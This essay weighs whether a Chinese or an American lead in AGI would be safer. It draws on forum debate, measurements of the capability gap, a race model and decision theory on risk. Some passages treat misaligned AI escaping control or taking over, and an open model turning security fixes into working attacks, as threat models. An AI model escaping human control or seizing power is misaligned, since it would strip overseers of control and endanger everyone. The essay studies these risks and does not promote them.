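# Would China or the United States be the safer leader in artificial general intelligence?

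## The question and the argument from variance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Many people who expect AGI soon also expect superintelligence to follow, because an AGI could do the research that leads to better AI. The United States and China are the two main contenders to build AGI first, and many people in the American technology industry and in Washington assume that the world would be safer with the United States in the lead. A lead here means how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's, in time or capability.

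Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. If it fails badly, the result could be a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue other aims and nobody can stop them. Success would not by itself make AGI safe, because controllable AGI does what those in charge of it want, and they could be a cruel government.

Each contender consists of several organisations with different interests. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controls the Chinese state, whose ministries and courts carry out its policy. Companies such as DeepSeek build most of the country's AI systems. In the United States, the federal government regulates, funds and buys AI, while private laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading systems. A "CCP lead" therefore means that Chinese companies are ahead and that the party can decide what happens to their systems. With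 an "American lead", it is unclear whether a president, a chief executive or some combination of the two would decide.

### How the debate arose

People who prefer an American lead have more often stated that preference than argued for it. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned of an authoritarian future in which hostile nations or movements use AI to "cement and expand their power". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that a "much darker Chinese vision" must not displace the American way of life. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Companies that would gain from lighter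 regulation have a reason to repeat the claim, so its frequency is weak evidence that it is true.

The assumption is also familiar to people who worry about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the view that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that the "free world" gets it first. On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a participant in the discussion *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* described "China will, & then we lose" as one of the most common objections to slowing American research.

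*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025), an April post on LessWrong, asked whether anyone had ever justified the assumption that AGI would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government (USG). Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, doubted that AGI would serve any nation's interest but assumed it would for the sake of argument, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AGI aligned with "Democracy", "Confucianism" or the American Constitution. Tomás B. did not find it obvious that an outsider should support either side, and thought the CCP seemed well ahead if the intelligence of the governing class mattered.

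Commenters left 87 comments under Tomás B.'s post without reaching agreement. In the highest-scoring one, Erich Grunewald argued that censorship would hide accidents and reckless decisions in China, and that American institutions place more checks on anyone who tries to seize power. He added that people seldom choose which country gets AGI; more often, they choose whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. Jackson Wagner thought that China had a much smaller community of researchers working on the dangers of superintelligence. Mitchell_Porter replied by citing a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which had counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems.

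Commenters also disagreed about who would control an American AGI. AnthonyC expected a company to build it, and thought a Chinese company's AGI would be more likely to share the CCP's aims than an American company's would be to share the current administration's. He wrote in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that it would matter a great deal whether the system followed the Trump administration, the Constitution or the leadership of Google or OpenAI. Afterimage, replying to a similar point, compared AGI to a nuclear bomb and argued that if a private company had built the first one, the government would hardly have let the company decide on its use. Both were giving opinions about an unprecedented event, and neither offered much evidence. Their comments do show that comparing the two governments may leave out the people who matter most on the American side.

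A user on the EA Forum asked nearly the same question in *How confident are you that it's preferable for America*. The user wanted to know whether evidence supported the belief that an American lead would be better, or whether that belief was patriotism in disguise. Answers ranged from a tentative preference for the United States to indifference, on the view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone whichever country built it.

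Two essays then discussed the question at greater length. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, agreed with the usual view that an American lead is better. He thought that average welfare in a CCP-led future might be fairly high, but that it would miss most of the value that a more open society could reach through moral and political change. A LessWrong essay from June 2026 was ambivalent by the end. Its writer had at first preferred an American lead, but came to think that the CCP's concern for its own power might make it more willing to stop a dangerous system. The essay concluded that China was unlikely to win and that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one.

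### From a comment to an argument

The argument from variance comes from a short exchange far down the thread under Tomás B.'s post. A commenter had asked Tomás B. whether he was freer than the average Chinese citizen. He was unsure, and didn't know how to weigh free speech against low crime and competent local government. Another commenter, momom2, said that in their experience Chinese people must constantly mind the censorship, which momom2 would find abhorrent, but that life in China also has many benefits, mostly in quality of life and personal safety. Overall, momom2 was "unconvinced" that their own government was the better one. But momom2 thought a CCP lead in developing AGI would bring "a lot more variance in possible outcomes", with a higher likelihood of both "S-risk and benevolent singleton". The comment had a score of 3 when the thread's top comment had 66.

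An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, with no effective rival. A benevolent singleton would use that position for the good of everyone. Variance measures spread. If X is the value of an outcome and μ is the mean of X over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, then the variance is the mean of (X − μ)².

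Outcomes can have the same average but a different spread. In an invented example, an outcome is worth −10, 0 or +10, and each extreme has a probability of 5% under a steady leader and 20% under a volatile one. The mean is 0 in both cases, but the variance is 10 under the steady leader and 40 under the volatile one. Variance can also rise without any change at the extremes, for instance if middling outcomes become more scattered. The comment is more specific than a claim about variance, because it names one outcome at each end of the distribution. Statisticians call these improbable ends the tails, and call a tail fatter when its outcomes are more probable.

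Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Which country is better governed on average does not settle which would be the safer leader in AGI.
2. A CCP lead has fatter tails at both ends: it makes very bad outcomes and very good outcomes more likely than an American lead does.
3. The outcome may be irreversible.
4. When an outcome may be irreversible, its spread should outweigh its average.

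Therefore the United States is the safer leader.

Premises 1 and 2 are based on momom2's comment. momom2 did not state premises 3 and 4, which are a reconstruction, or draw the conclusion. The argument needs steps like these because a claim about spread does not by itself favour either leader. In the numerical example, a person who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the steady leader.

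Premise 1 makes the argument unusual among defences of an American lead, because its supporters need not think the United States is admirable, or even the better governed of the two countries. They can accept much of what Tomás B. said about competence and still object to a CCP lead.

Premise 2 is a comparison, and evidence about China alone cannot establish it. Several commenters under Tomás B.'s post gave reasons to doubt it:

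- Vladimir_Nesov thought that, given how little anyone knows about alignment, the outcome would come from approximately the same distribution whoever set off the final acceleration.
- The commenter robo saw more variance within countries than between them, and warned against treating a country as a single point. Their example was a disruptive company committed to free software, which happened to be Chinese.
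- Ben feared that Americans regard their values as universal truths, while a Chinese AI might leave foreigners to their own ways. On his view worldwide domination by a single power, which he considered the worst outcome, is likelier under an American lead.
- Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier American administrations might have gone on behaving democratically out of inertia, whereas the current one would eagerly seize overwhelming power.

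If Ben and Thane Ruthenis are right, very bad outcomes under American leadership are more likely than the argument from variance assumes, and the difference between the countries shrinks or even reverses. Another objection concerns the worst outcomes under Chinese leadership. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* traces the internment of the Uyghurs to Xi Jinping's fear of revolt. Nobody could revolt against the ruler of a superintelligence, so such a ruler would have no reason to build camps. OscarD considered a similar possibility but noted that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched. The objection also applies only to repression driven by fear, and rulers may be cruel for other reasons.

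The case for premise 3 is that AGI could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. A government with that advantage could cause lock-in, a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI for repression that would be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Democracies face this danger too. In Tomás B.'s thread, sanyer argued that any group in control of a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that democratic checks would not survive this.

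Premise 4 is a principle about how to choose, and facts about China or the United States cannot confirm it. A person who accepts it gives up some chance of a very good future to avoid a very bad one. Whether this is wise depends on how good and how bad the two extremes are, and how likely each is.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Participants in the debate use "safer" in at least three ways. A country may be the safer leader because its AI systems are less likely to escape human control, because the people who control those systems are less likely to abuse them, or because it offers a better long-run future once both dangers have passed. Jackson Wagner's *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* separates the first two. He wrote that people should ask whether a country's laboratories seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before they ask what its leaders would do with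 one.

A comment by jmh in the same thread implies that China would rank first for keeping control of AI but second for preventing its abuse. jmh supposed that China would probably build an AI that serves the party and the empire. It might be more corrigible (readier to accept correction from the people in charge) and less likely to decide to kill everyone, but its obedience would make it more dangerous under a bad ruler. An American system would be more likely to kill everyone but would probably limit its owners more. jmh was guessing from China's long experience of imperial administration, and Jackson Wagner's point about safety research suggests the opposite ranking on control. But the example only has to be possible to show that the question of which country is safer has no single answer.

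The long-run future can fall far short of what was possible even if people keep control of AI and most of them live fairly well. OscarD described a CCP-led world like this and still counted it as a great loss.

The variance comment involves more than one of these meanings. A benevolent singleton under the CCP would require the party to keep control of its AI, whereas vast suffering could result from either a cruel ruler or a loss of control. Differences between the two governments matter most if they keep control of their AI. In one answer in *How confident are you that it's preferable for America*, a writer who grew up in Hong Kong therefore compared the two only in cases where alignment at least partly succeeds.

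Calling one country the safer leader also requires saying for whom it would be safer. Dea L, another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, objected that people who call a Chinese AGI worse often don't say for whom. An American citizen might reasonably expect better treatment from an American-led order, but a Nigerian or a Chilean could infer little from that.

A ranking also omits the size of the difference. As an illustration, the commenter R S supposed a 15% chance of catastrophe under an American lead and 22% under a Chinese one. R S warned that if Americans treat this gap as a reason to race at full speed, they may raise the risk under an American lead by more than seven points.

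## What a national lead is worth

Researchers measure a lead in capability or in time. The lead in capability is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same tests on the same day. The lead in time is the number of months since an American system first reached the level of today's best Chinese system. Most arguments about safety depend on the lead in time, because a leader could use those months for testing and alignment.

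### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

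For 2026, the nearest substitute is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI put the best open models an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. This estimate was generous to open models, because it counted one as level with an older closed model unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in capability was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier. Much the same data therefore support estimates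 from four to seven months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American laboratories do not always release their best systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in hacking skills alone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as an American model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps two American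 models had made in April 2026.

In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. A system that far behind can still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

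Other reports describe near parity. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" and put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% in October. The business magazine Inc. Russia attributes the same figure to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who had put the gap at about 9% in May. It adds that NIST, an American standards agency, had judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

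A lead that is small in percentage terms can still amount to many months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5, though OpenAI released it more than eight months later. Percentages also depend on where the scale begins and how close the best models are to its ceiling, so they are a poor guide to how long a follower would need to catch up.

Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that hurt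 Chinese models, so not all of this difference is new. Tom's Hardware projected that the gap would reach as much as nine months. The gaps measured in 2026 range from about four to eight months, and the latest signs point to a longer American lead.

### Chips and other inputs

The best reason to expect the American lead to last is China's shortage of advanced chips. American export controls keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Chinese companies had partly got round the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November 2026 the US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai had allegedly postponed new models for lack of chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's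 Rubin chip and moves data in and out of memory about a fifth as fast.

Chinese developers also face new obstacles to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused them of distilling American models on a large scale, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. If it does, they could follow closely for years without ever passing the models they learn from.

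China's advantages in other areas probably matter less. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several of them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### A longer or a shorter lead

The United States is several months ahead, so there is rarely a choice between "AGI in the US" and "AGI in China", as Erich Grunewald pointed out in Tomás B.'s thread. Chip controls and similar policies mostly affect how many months pass between an American company building AGI and a Chinese company doing so.

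A longer American lead is valuable only if, in the extra months, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage over China or American developers make their systems safer. In the first case, the length of the lead decides whether one country dominates. If neither happens, a lead of nine months is worth little more than a lead of four.

This weakens the argument from variance as a reason for adopting a policy. Even if extreme outcomes are much more likely under a CCP lead, a policy reduces that risk only to the extent that it makes a CCP lead less likely. If China would have come second anyway, the policy's value depends on what Americans do with the extra time.

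### How a race erodes safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

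Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

What the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows any capability, including its own, then all n teams choose the same level of safety:

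s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller.

Adding teams to the race makes it less safe, because a team's caution does good only if that team wins. Each new rival makes that less likely, while skimping on safety remains as useful as before.

If every team knows every team's capability, and the strongest leads the next by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It will do so if it prefers its own riskier victory to the leader's safer one, meaning that s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety level no higher than Δ/e. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can therefore be perfectly safe. When the lead is smaller than that, any further reduction makes a disaster more likely.

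With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know everything, the average lead is one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67% on average. With three teams, the chance is 67% if they know nothing and 75% if they know everything. Knowledge raises the risk because a close follower can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to give some up first. Teams that know only their own capability also take more risk on average than teams that know nothing. In that case, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger if enmity is very low, because the winner of a larger field tends to be more capable and can take more care and still win.

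The teams in this simple model cannot negotiate, and they know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, which no real laboratory knows. The model also treats all teams alike, so swapping the names "China" and "United States" would not change the results. Even so, rivalry alone creates a high risk of disaster in the model.

In the model, beliefs about the lead matter as much as the lead itself. Qian observes that Americans have kept describing China as "catching up" even though it consistently trailed in tests. A leader that underestimates its lead in this way will take risks that the real gap does not require.

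### Who leads and how close the race is

The United States has led China by at least four months on Epoch's index since 2023. China would have to catch up before it could lead, so most scenarios in which it leads at the crucial moment are ones in which the race was close. A close race leaves less time for safety, whoever wins. Any comparison of the danger under a Chinese lead with the danger under an American one is therefore confounded, because it is partly a comparison of close races with races that had a clear leader.

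In the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* ("x risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), a commenter guessed that about two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win came from a higher risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and three fifths from a worse long-run future if no such takeover happened. But the commenter added that a Chinese win goes together with a close race, which probably raises the takeover risk by itself. Some of the two fifths may therefore be due to the close race rather than to China. The three fifths are less affected, because they depend on what the winner does with an AI it controls. They also include the harm from the CCP using AI to seize power, since the commenter counted only seizures of power by misaligned AI as takeovers.

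The split is one person's rough guess. Another participant had heard the same people cite takeover risk at one time and Chinese values at another, which suggests that many who prefer an American lead have not settled on a reason.

### When a push for the lead does net harm

Take R S's figures of a 15% risk of catastrophe under an American lead and 22% under a Chinese one. Suppose also that the United States has a 70% chance of leading, and that a determined push would raise this to 90%. The total risk is then:

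- without the push, 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 22% = 17.1%
- with the push, 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 22% = 15.7%

The push cuts the risk by 1.4 percentage points if it has no side effects. If it also makes both countries rush, and that adds more than 1.4 points to the risk in each, the push does more harm than good. This threshold is far below the seven points R S warned of, because the push changes the leader in only a fifth of cases but speeds up the race in all of them.

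The confound makes the margin even smaller. For example, the risk might be 12% when the United States leads comfortably, 20% when it leads narrowly and 22% when China leads narrowly. If three eighths of American leads are narrow, the average risk under an American lead is 15%, as R S supposed. The risk under a Chinese lead is seven points higher, but only two of those points are due to China being ahead. The other five are due to the lead being narrow. A push that turned narrow Chinese leads into narrow American ones in a fifth of cases would therefore cut the total risk by only 0.4 points.

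All these figures are invented, and different ones could favour the push. With these figures, turning a narrow American lead into a comfortable one would cut the risk by eight points.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Supporters of a large American lead can build on that last figure. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* wanted the United States further ahead mainly so that it could use part of the lead to work on safety without needing China's agreement. Another argued that an American pause lasts only until the runners-up catch up, so a longer lead allows a longer pause. China might also take an American proposal for a worldwide ban more seriously if the United States were not losing.

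Part of the case is that some safety may require little extra spending. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a developer who spent about 5% more than short-term commercial interest dictates might have about a 50% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He was asked in the thread how much spending would reduce the risk to 25%, 10% or 1%, but no answer from him is recorded there.

A bigger difficulty is that no American company could use the whole national lead on its own. On Epoch's index in spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, while the best Chinese model was nearly eight points behind OpenAI's. At the rate of progress Epoch measures, a three-point gain takes less than three months. An American company that stopped for six months would be overtaken by another American company well before a Chinese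 one caught up. To use the whole lead, the companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because their government made them.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", as Qian quotes it, says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of CCP-associated projects, and should keep that lead "as large as possible". This rule limits how much they can slow down but sets no minimum. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without such a figure, the United States can always put off slowing down in order to enlarge its lead, and doing so through faster American research brings dangerous systems closer.

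No American government or leading laboratory seems to have promised to give up a stated number of months of its lead for safety, although some laboratories paused training after incidents in 2026. The CCP has had no lead at the frontier to give up, so its record cannot show whether it would do better.

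## When the spread of outcomes matters more than the average

The last premise of the argument from variance is that when outcomes may be irreversible, their spread should matter more than their average. This contradicts the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Spread plays no part in that calculation, so the premise needs a further justification.

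### Two leads with the same average

Suppose people could score every possible future, with 0 for a world without people or other feeling beings. Under the argument's assumptions, an American lead is steady (Lead A) and a CCP lead is volatile (Lead B). All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +100 | 5% | 19% |
| Middling | +40 | 94% | 74% |
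| Worst | −100 | 1% | 7% |

Both leads have a mean of 41.6. For A the sum is 0.05 × 100 + 0.94 × 40 − 0.01 × 100, and for B it is 0.19 × 100 + 0.74 × 40 − 0.07 × 100. The variance is about 373 under A and 2,053 under B. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the outcomes, is about 19 under A and 45 under B. Both extreme outcomes are more likely under B, which matches the argument's claim about a CCP lead, but a person who maximises expected value has no preference between A and B.

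That tie is fragile. It breaks as soon as either tail reaches further:

| Best outcome | Worst outcome | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| +100 | −1,000 | 32.6 | −21.4 |
| +1,000 | −100 | 86.6 | 212.6 |
| +1,000 | −1,000 | 77.6 | 149.6 |

Compared with A, B takes 20 percentage points of probability away from the middling outcome and moves 14 of them to the best outcome and six to the worst. B therefore has the higher mean whenever

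14 × (best − 40) > 6 × (40 − worst).

This is why B still has the higher average when both tails reach ten times as far. If B had moved ten points each way instead, its average in the original example would have been 33.6, lower than A's. The comment that started the argument from variance didn't specify how far the two tails reach or how much extra probability each one holds, so it doesn't establish which country's lead has the better average.

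### What it means for one option to be riskier

Economists have a stricter notion of risk than variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one uncertain quantity Y is riskier than another, X, with the same mean. They proved that three natural answers agree:

- Y is X plus noise, meaning a random amount Z whose average is zero whatever value X takes.
- No risk-averse person prefers Y to X. A risk-averse person here is someone with a concave utility function, for whom each further unit of value adds no more than the one before.
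- Y has more weight in its tails, because it results from moving probability outwards from the centre of X without changing the mean.

Such a move is a mean-preserving spread. In its simplest form it changes the probabilities of four values, a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < a₄, by amounts γ₁ to γ₄ that satisfy

γ₁ = −γ₂ ≥ 0, γ₄ = −γ₃ ≥ 0 and a₁γ₁ + a₂γ₂ + a₃γ₃ + a₄γ₄ = 0.

Lead B is a mean-preserving spread of lead A in which the two middle values are both 40. The changes in probability leave the average the same, because 0.06 × (−100) − 0.20 × 40 + 0.14 × 100 = 0. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) later found an error in one step of the proof in *Increasing Risk: I. A Definition* and repaired it without changing the conclusions.

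Rothschild and Stiglitz considered variance as a fourth answer and showed that it differs from the other three. A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but an option can have a higher variance without being riskier in their sense. For example, suppose a lead C is worth −1,000 in one case out of 1,000 and about 42.6 otherwise. Its mean is again 41.6, and its standard deviation is about 33, well below B's 45. Some risk-averse people would still choose B because it can never turn out worse than −100, while others would choose C because it is much steadier.

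"More variance" is therefore not enough to make every risk-averse person oppose a CCP lead. That would require something like the relation between A and B, with a mean at least as high under an American lead. If B's mean were even slightly higher than A's, someone only faintly risk-averse would choose B. The argument from variance depends on the average more than its last premise implies.

### Aversion to risk

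The simplest way to account for spread is to give gains less weight as they grow. If every point above +40 counts for half, the best outcome is worth 70 instead of 100, and A scores 40.1 to B's 35.9. This concave scale favours A unless the best outcome is above +160 on the original scale, in which case B again scores higher.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different proposal, which leaves the values alone and changes how much each chance counts. In Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, she treats attitudes to risk as a third component of rational choice beside utilities and probabilities. Her formula starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. With the outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order from worst to best, a person begins with the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the probability of getting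 at least that much:

x₁ + P(at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + P(at least x₃) × (x₃ − x₂)

For B this is −100 + 0.93 × 140 + 0.19 × 60 = 41.6, as before. Buchak replaces each probability P with f(P), the weight the person gives to a chance P of doing at least that well. For a cautious person with f(P) = P², a 93% chance counts as about 86% and a 19% chance as less than 4%. A then scores 37.4 and B scores 23.3. The best outcome would have to be worth more than +520 for this person to choose B.

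It is disputed whether such caution is appropriate when other people's lives are at stake. Snowden (2015), in a paper on whether cautious donors should divide their money between charities, argues that risk aversion is unjustified for someone with altruistic preferences. One reason to agree is that people are cautious with their own money because each extra dollar does less for them, whereas the billionth good life is worth as much to the person who lives it as the first. This undermines the concave scale but does less damage to Buchak's proposal, which doesn't assume that further gains matter less. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, she extends the proposal to altruistic choices and shows that a donor's attitude to risk affects whether to prefer a small, certain good to a large, unlikely one.

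Deducting points for spread can also count risk twice. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines amounts of value by means of gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of the near-best future or extinction is better than the other future for certain. Measured this way, a score of +40 means that the middling future is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best one with extinction otherwise. These scores already include any aversion to risk, so there is no reason to deduct more for spread.

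### Giving suffering extra weight

Some people think extreme suffering is worse than an equal amount of happiness is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible future is much worse than the best one is good. They also doubt that badness has any limit, because making a dystopia larger, or its suffering more intense, could always make it twice as bad.

If the worst outcome counts k times as much, A scores 42.6 − k and B scores 48.6 − 7k. They tie when k is 1, and A is ahead at every higher weight. At k = 10, B is worse than an empty world. Someone who holds this view has a strong reason to avoid B, provided that the extra 6% really consists of futures full of suffering. But once they have revalued the outcomes, comparing the averages is enough to favor A, so their reason doesn't depend on the premise that spread matters more than the average.

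The view also creates a problem for anyone who uses it only to support an American lead. Once k exceeds 42.6, lead A is also worse than an empty world, so a consistent holder of the view would prefer no future to either lead. A more moderate holder may still find little to like in the best outcome, because vast good futures can contain some suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. If the value of good things levels off and a person adds up good and bad separately, the smaller future without anything bad can be better.

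### Irreversibility and the value of options

Suppose people living in the worst outcome can repair it to the middling one with probability r, and each repair adds 140 points. Since the worst outcome has a probability of 7% under B and 1% under A, B's mean rises by 9.8r and A's by 1.4r. If repair is certain, B reaches 51.4 and A reaches 43.0. A volatile leader is therefore attractive when people can undo its mistakes. Lock-in, however it happens, sets r to zero and removes this advantage.

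However, removing it only returns the two leads to a tie. Good outcomes may also be temporary. If the best outcome decays to the middling one with probability d, B loses 11.4d and A loses 3d. When r and d are equal, both means fall by 1.6r, so the leads remain tied whether the future is fully permanent or fully changeable. Irreversibility matters to the comparison only if people would have repaired bad futures more often than they lost good ones. That seems likely under governments that learn from their failures, but a ruler who clings to power may prevent repair long before anything becomes permanent.

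Economists call the benefit of being able to change course later option value. It supports A better than irreversibility alone does, because A leads to the middling outcome more often. If people in a middling world can later raise it to the best outcome with probability q, A gains 56.4q and B gains 44.4q. If repair and improvement are both possible but decay is not, A is ahead when q is more than 0.7r. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill wants humanity to aim for such a position rather than pursue one narrow picture of the ideal. He calls it "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

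This supports an American lead only if an American-led middling world would be easier to improve. Some commenters under Tomás B.'s post thought it would. AnthonyC pointed to America's tradition of self-determination and changing values. Another commenter expected that elections would give Americans a few chances to change direction radically before anything became permanent, while China might get none. These reasons concern institutions and would still apply if the two countries had the same variance in outcomes.

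### The case for taking the gamble

The best future may be so much better than an ordinary good one that gambling on it is worth the risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this premise most fully, although they are not writing about China. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and argue that few futures qualify, even among those that people today would find wonderful. If they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, to many futures that look excellent, even if those futures were guaranteed.

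Their argument rests partly on the idea that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as freedom and the treatment of digital minds. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 999 in 1,000 is worth 0.48. A single failure can ruin an otherwise excellent future, since four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1 multiply to less than 0.07.

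Scale also matters if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A pleasant world in one solar system would be worth almost nothing compared with the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply three views of value to a choice that resembles A and B. A safe option offers a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of "common-sense utopia" (a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, mostly around one star) and a 5% chance of extinction. A daring option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. With their illustrative values, and with the best and worst feasible futures standing in for the near-best future and the dystopia, the expected values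 are:

| View of value | Safe option | Daring option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good, and a far lower floor for bad | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The facts are the same in every row. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that, for a person unsure which view is right, the method of weighing the views can determine which option comes out ahead. If the best future is assumed to be better than extinction by the same amount on all three views, the safe option is easily ahead. If the views are scaled to have the same variance, the options are close, with the safe one slightly ahead. When Moorhouse and MacAskill compared the views in pairs, looking for differences in value on which the two views agree, the daring option was ahead by a wide margin.

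One reply open to a defender of lead A is that if we make a bold assumption about the best outcomes, we could make an equally bold one about the worst. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a related objection to the model of multiplied factors. Because every factor lies between 0 and 1, the model has no futures worse than nothing, although people could easily bring such futures about. Leaving them out makes a gamble look better than it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill do include such futures elsewhere in their essay, and the last row of the table shows how much they can matter.

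Another reply disputes the assumption that value has no limit. Someone who accepts it must prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can seem fanatical, but answer that most views on which value has a limit are also hard to satisfy, since on many of them even a tiny share of suffering would prevent a mostly great future. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed, so it need not be barren or neutral.

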